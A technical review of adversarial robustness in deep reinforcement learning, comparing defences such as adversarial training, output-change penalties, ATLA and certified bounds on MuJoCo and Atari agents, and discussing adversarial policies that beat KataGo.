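Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained PPO policies for simulated bodies while an attack perturbed the observations in half or all of the training steps. The table shows the trained policies' returns without an attack.

| Body | Ordinary training | Half the steps attacked | All steps attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 | 174 | 6 |
| Walker2d | 4,620 | −11 | −113 |
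| Humanoid | 5,271 | 234 | 141 |

None of the policies trained under attack learned its task, but this kind of training doesn't always fail that way. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* tested similar training, based on Pattanaik and colleagues' attack, and the resulting policies earned returns of 2,755 on Hopper and 4,058 on Walker2d without an attack. But training against this weaker attack didn't protect them from the strongest attacks, which cut those returns to 291 and 733, below the 636 and 1,086 that ordinary PPO policies kept.

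Atari agents had similar trouble. Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained a DQN on Pong while attacking half of its training frames. The trained agent scored 10.1 without an attack, compared with 21.0 after ordinary training, and still fell to −21 under a PGD attack. Kos and Song had earlier retrained a Pong agent on perturbed frames, which gave only limited robustness according to *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025).

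### A teacher that learns from clean frames

*Online Robustness Training for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Fischer, Stalder and colleagues, 2019) avoids the problem by splitting a DQN into a Q-network and a student network.

1. The student plays the game, and the program records the states, actions and rewards.
2. The Q-network learns from these recordings by the ordinary DQN method, without added perturbations.
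3. For each recorded state s, PGD finds a perturbed version s′ that makes the student less likely to take its preferred action.
4. The student learns to choose, when it sees s′, the action that the Q-network prefers in s.

The student's loss is −log p(a* | s′), where a* is the action with the highest Q-value in s, according to the Q-network, and p is the softmax of the student's outputs. This action serves as a label, which reinforcement learning does not otherwise provide. The student may still play badly early in training, but Q-learning can learn the right values from another policy's play if that policy explores enough. After training, only the student plays.

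The table shows average scores over 15 games. The attack is four-step PGD with ε = 0.004, or about one 8-bit brightness level.

| Game | DQN: no attack | DQN: PGD | Student: no attack | Student: PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 33.0 | 0.0 | 29.3 | 27.9 |
| BankHeist | 222.0 | 3.3 | 112.7 | 121.3 |
| Pong | 20.2 | −20.7 | 16.7 | 15.9 |
| Boxing | 95.9 | −2.8 | 93.3 | 70.3 |
| RoadRunner | 9,407 | 0 | 11,920 | 9,293 |

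Fischer and colleagues describe the student's unattacked scores as only slightly lower than the DQN's, but that isn't true for BankHeist. Scores in that game are noisy, however, because the agents usually clear one level and then earn almost nothing on the next.

Another attack used during training pushes the agent towards its preferred action instead of away from it, so the agent seems to be learning well but does worse once the perturbations stop. In Freeway, the attack cut the DQN's score without perturbations from 33.0 to 21.7, while the student scored 32.9. It hardly affected the DQN in Pong and BankHeist.

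The student can also learn to choose actions that are guaranteed not to change under any permitted perturbation. For each unit in the network, the program computes a range that covers every permitted perturbation, rather than a single value. If each input can move by up to ε, a weighted sum of inputs can move by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights, as in the derivation of FGSM. Suppose two actions have outputs of 2.0 and 1.5, and each can move by up to 0.2. Their ranges are 1.8 to 2.2 and 1.3 to 1.7, so no permitted perturbation can change the choice. If each could move by up to 0.3, the ranges would overlap and the choice would not be guaranteed, though there might still be no successful attack.

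With this training, the guaranteed ε averaged between 1.1 and 2.0 brightness levels in the five games, compared with almost zero for the DQN. Because these are averages, some frames may still lack a guarantee against a change of one level. The training also lowered scores sharply in some games. The score in Pong fell from 20.2 to 5.1, though in Freeway it fell only from 33.0 to 32.5.

### Penalising changes in the output

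Zhang, Chen and colleagues add a penalty to the agent's training loss instead of perturbing its observations while it plays. The penalty discourages changes in the policy's action probabilities under permitted perturbations. This approach is motivated by their upper bound on the damage from an attack, although the bound is too loose to guarantee much.

For a PPO policy with mean action μ(s) and covariance Σ, the penalty at each visited state s is the maximum, over all permitted observations ŝ, of

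½(μ(ŝ) − μ(s))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(ŝ) − μ(s)).

This is half the quantity that their own attack on continuous actions maximises. For DDPG, an algorithm whose policy outputs a single action π(s) with no randomness, the penalty is proportional to the largest distance ‖π(ŝ) − π(s)‖₂. For a DQN with preferred action a* in s, it is

max{ max [Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*)], −c },

where the inner maximum is over all permitted ŝ and all actions other than a*, and c is a small positive number. Suppose c = 1. If a* leads the runner-up by only 0.1 under the worst perturbation, the penalty is −0.1, and training widens the gap. Once the gap reaches 1, the penalty stays at −1 and has no further effect.

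Finding the worst ŝ is itself an attack, and it can be done by gradient search, as in attacks on trained policies. The alternative is convex relaxation, which replaces the network's nonlinear units with simpler bounds to compute an upper limit on the penalty. Training can then reduce this limit, which the worst-case penalty cannot exceed, without finding the worst ŝ.

The table shows scores under ten-step PGD at ε = 1/255. Each cell gives the score without an attack, then the score under attack.

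| Training | Pong | Freeway | BankHeist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DQN | 21.0 / −21.0 | 34.0 / 0.0 | 1,308 / 56 |
| Half the frames attacked | 10.1 / −21.0 | 25.4 / 0.0 | 1,126 / 9 |
| Penalty, PGD search | 21.0 / 21.0 | 33.9 / 23.7 | 1,245 / 1,006 |
| Penalty, convex relaxation | 21.0 / 21.0 | 30.0 / 30.0 | 1,235 / 1,232 |

Zhang, Chen and colleagues used convex relaxation to prove that no permitted perturbation would change any action during their Pong and Freeway games. They could prove this for 98.4% of actions in BankHeist and 47.5% in RoadRunner. The version trained with PGD did well under attack but had no such proofs. A proof for every action also guarantees the score. When some actions lack one, the possible loss depends on what follows them, which is usually too complicated to bound.

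The penalty helped PPO policies too. On Humanoid, the lowest return under the attacks tested rose from 884 to 6,074, and the return without an attack rose from 5,271 to 6,624. The improvement on Hopper was much smaller, from 734 to 1,403 under attack.

### Training against a learned attacker

Keeping a policy's output steady doesn't fix a policy that is fragile for other reasons, such as one that takes the agent close to traps and relies on accurate observations of its position. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* therefore trains the agent against SA-RL, the attacker trained with reinforcement learning. The method, ATLA, alternates between two stages.

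1. Hold the attacker fixed, let the agent play on the false observations, and update the agent to earn more reward.
2. Hold the agent fixed, and update the attacker to reduce the agent's reward.

Memory can also help an agent that sees false observations, since earlier observations help it work out where it really is. In the paper's grid world, a policy with memory earned an almost perfect reward despite false reports of its position. The agents that control simulated bodies in the paper use an LSTM for memory.

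Each cell below gives the return without an attack, then the lowest return across six kinds of attack. For each method, the table shows the agent with median robustness out of 21 agents.

| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 3,167 / 636 | 4,472 / 1,086 | 7,117 / −660 | 5,687 / −872 |
| Penalty only | 3,705 / 1,076 | 4,487 / 2,908 | 3,632 / 3,028 | 4,292 / 2,511 |
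| ATLA, no memory | 2,559 / 976 | 3,138 / 2,213 | 5,417 / 2,170 | 4,894 / 33 |
| ATLA, memory | 3,487 / 1,224 | 3,920 / 3,219 | 5,766 / 2,485 | 5,612 / 716 |
| ATLA, memory and penalty | 3,291 / 1,772 | 3,842 / 3,239 | 6,157 / 4,806 | 5,359 / 3,765 |

Memory without ATLA gave little or no protection, and an LSTM policy with ordinary training had a return of −886 under attack on HalfCheetah. The penalty mattered most on Ant, which has 111 inputs. A network with more inputs probably gives an attacker more ways to distort its output, and the penalty directly limits that distortion. On Hopper, the penalty did not match ATLA at any weight tested, and the largest weight cut the unattacked return to 1,436.

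### Stronger attacks and lower scores

These results depend on which attacks are used to test the agents. When Sun and colleagues attacked the same kinds of defended agents with PA-AD at the same ε, the agents earned much lower returns. They also trained their own agents against PA-AD and called this training method PA-ATLA. Each cell below gives an agent's lowest return under earlier attacks, then its return under PA-AD.

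| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty only | 1,076 / 856 | 2,908 / 1,042 | 3,028 / 2,512 | 2,511 / −1,296 |
| ATLA, memory and penalty | 1,772 / 1,232 | 3,239 / 1,224 | 4,806 / 2,576 | 3,765 / 220 |
| PA-ATLA | 1,529 / 2,521 | 3,450 / 2,248 | 4,872 / 3,840 | 3,694 / 2,986 |

The Ant agent trained with the penalty had seemed to keep more than half of its return, but PA-AD reduced that return to below zero. PA-ATLA kept more of its return, though on Hopper it did worse under SA-RL than under the attack it had trained against. Like those of the earlier agents, its reported returns are only the lowest that anyone had found at the time.

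*On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (late 2025) measured how training against the strongest attacker affects a policy's return. For Ant, a simulated robot, this training raised the lowest return under attack from −3,107 to 1,648 but cut the return without an attack from 5,381 to 1,709. Across four simulated robots, the return without an attack fell by 32% to 72%.

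This trade-off needn't be inherent in the task. If no permitted perturbation changes which action is best, some policy is optimal both with and without an attack. The three-state example in which no policy was best from every state does not meet this condition, because its attacker could report any state as any other. The paper attributes the trade-off seen in practice to the path that training takes. A strong attacker lowers the measured value of every fragile policy, including those the agent would have to pass through to reach a better one. Training by small steps can then get stuck at a policy that is robust but poor. In a toy problem, robust training got stuck at such a policy from about a third of the starting policies.

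The proposed remedy, BARPO, trains against an attacker that changes the agent's action probabilities as much as possible, rather than one that minimises the agent's return. It also keeps ordinary training as part of the objective. Without an attack, the resulting policies had returns between 3,684 and 5,024, close to or above those of ordinary PPO. The worst of six attacks still reduced these returns by between 34% and 64%.

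The BARPO paper claims higher worst-case returns than all its baselines, but the baselines don't include PA-ATLA. BARPO's lowest returns were 1,340 on Hopper, 2,699 on Walker2d, 3,181 on HalfCheetah and 2,825 on Ant. PA-ATLA's published figures, from 2021, are higher on all of these except Walker2d. The comparison is rough, because the agents and attackers came from separate training runs and returns varied widely between episodes, but it suggests worst-case returns have improved little since 2021.

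*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) continues research on choosing a suitable attack strength. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* describes a 2024 attack that links perturbations over time and lowers the returns of robust agents more than earlier attacks did.

### Perturbations at lower frequencies

Training can also change which perturbations work best. In *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies*, Korkmaz (2021) compared ordinary Atari agents with agents trained using Zhang, Chen and colleagues' method. For each agent, she looked for the smallest perturbation that would change its preferred action. She then used a Fourier transform to split the perturbation into patterns, from low-frequency ones that vary gradually across the screen to high-frequency ones that change from pixel to pixel.

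In RoadRunner, BankHeist and Freeway, the perturbations for the adversarially trained agents had more of their energy at low frequencies than those for ordinary agents. Korkmaz infers that the adversarially trained agents may be more sensitive to low-frequency changes, but the spectra alone can't establish this. For example, an ordinary agent might change its action after a high-frequency perturbation of size 1 or a low-frequency one of size 3, while an adversarially trained agent might need a high-frequency perturbation of size 10 or a low-frequency one of size 5. The smallest successful perturbation would then be low-frequency for the adversarially trained agent, even though that agent is less sensitive at both frequencies. A direct test would compare how large a low-frequency perturbation each agent can withstand.

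Korkmaz also reports that perturbations within the certified defence's limit of 1/255 overcame it. A valid proof rules this out for the frame it covers, and Zhang, Chen and colleagues had proofs for every action in their Freeway games. The two results are compatible if she attacked the version trained with PGD, which had no proofs, or frames that the proofs didn't cover.

In a second experiment, Korkmaz set one pixel at a time to zero and recorded how much value the agent lost if its action changed. In Pong, the losses were spread over the equivalent of about 2,500 equally important pixels for the ordinary agent, but only about four for the one trained against perturbations. She sees this as evidence that such training removes some weaknesses and creates others. However, an agent could just as well have fewer important pixels because it is harder to mislead. Setting a bright pixel to zero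 also changes it by far more than the 1/255 that the agent was trained to withstand.

### Opponents who play by the rules

Some attackers can't edit an agent's observations but can act in the same environment. In *Adversarial Policies*, Adam Gleave and colleagues held a victim's policy fixed in simulated contests and trained an opponent against it with ordinary reinforcement learning, which requires no gradient through the victim. The opponents won reliably, though often not by playing well. In a contest where the victim had to run past its opponent, the opponent collapsed on the ground in an odd posture and the victim fell over. Victims that couldn't see the opponent's position did better against this behavior.

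*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* points out that such an opponent changes the real state of the environment, not just what the agent sees. In principle, this makes defence easier, because an agent facing a fixed opponent receives accurate observations and has an ordinary learning problem, while an agent with false observations has to infer the true state.

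Work on Go shows how hard defence can still be. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues reported that opponents they trained won more than 97% of games against KataGo, even at settings where it plays far better than any person. The opponents were not strong Go players. In the best-known version of the attack, KataGo builds a ring of stones and rates the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. The attack also worked on other Go programs, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help.

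KataGo remained vulnerable after training against the attack. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences: training on hand-made positions, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different network design. Some of these stopped the known attacks, but none withstood newly trained attackers. Agents trained to resist earlier attacks on their observations had already proved vulnerable to PA-AD in the same way.

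KataGo received the correct board position throughout these games, so the perturbation was zero. Even a proof that no small perturbation could change its moves would not have prevented the losses. Such a proof covers only inputs close to a given board, and it doesn't show that the move is good or that the program will play well in unusual positions an opponent can reach by legal moves. High scores under small perturbations are therefore weak evidence that an agent is safe against opponents who can study it and adapt.

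Robustness to perturbed observations is still useful despite the Go results. A robot with noisy sensors needs it, as does an agent whose video feed someone can alter, and the proofs for Pong rule out the attacks they cover. KataGo wasn't trained against small perturbations, so the Go results don't show whether such training would make an agent easier or harder for an opponent to exploit.
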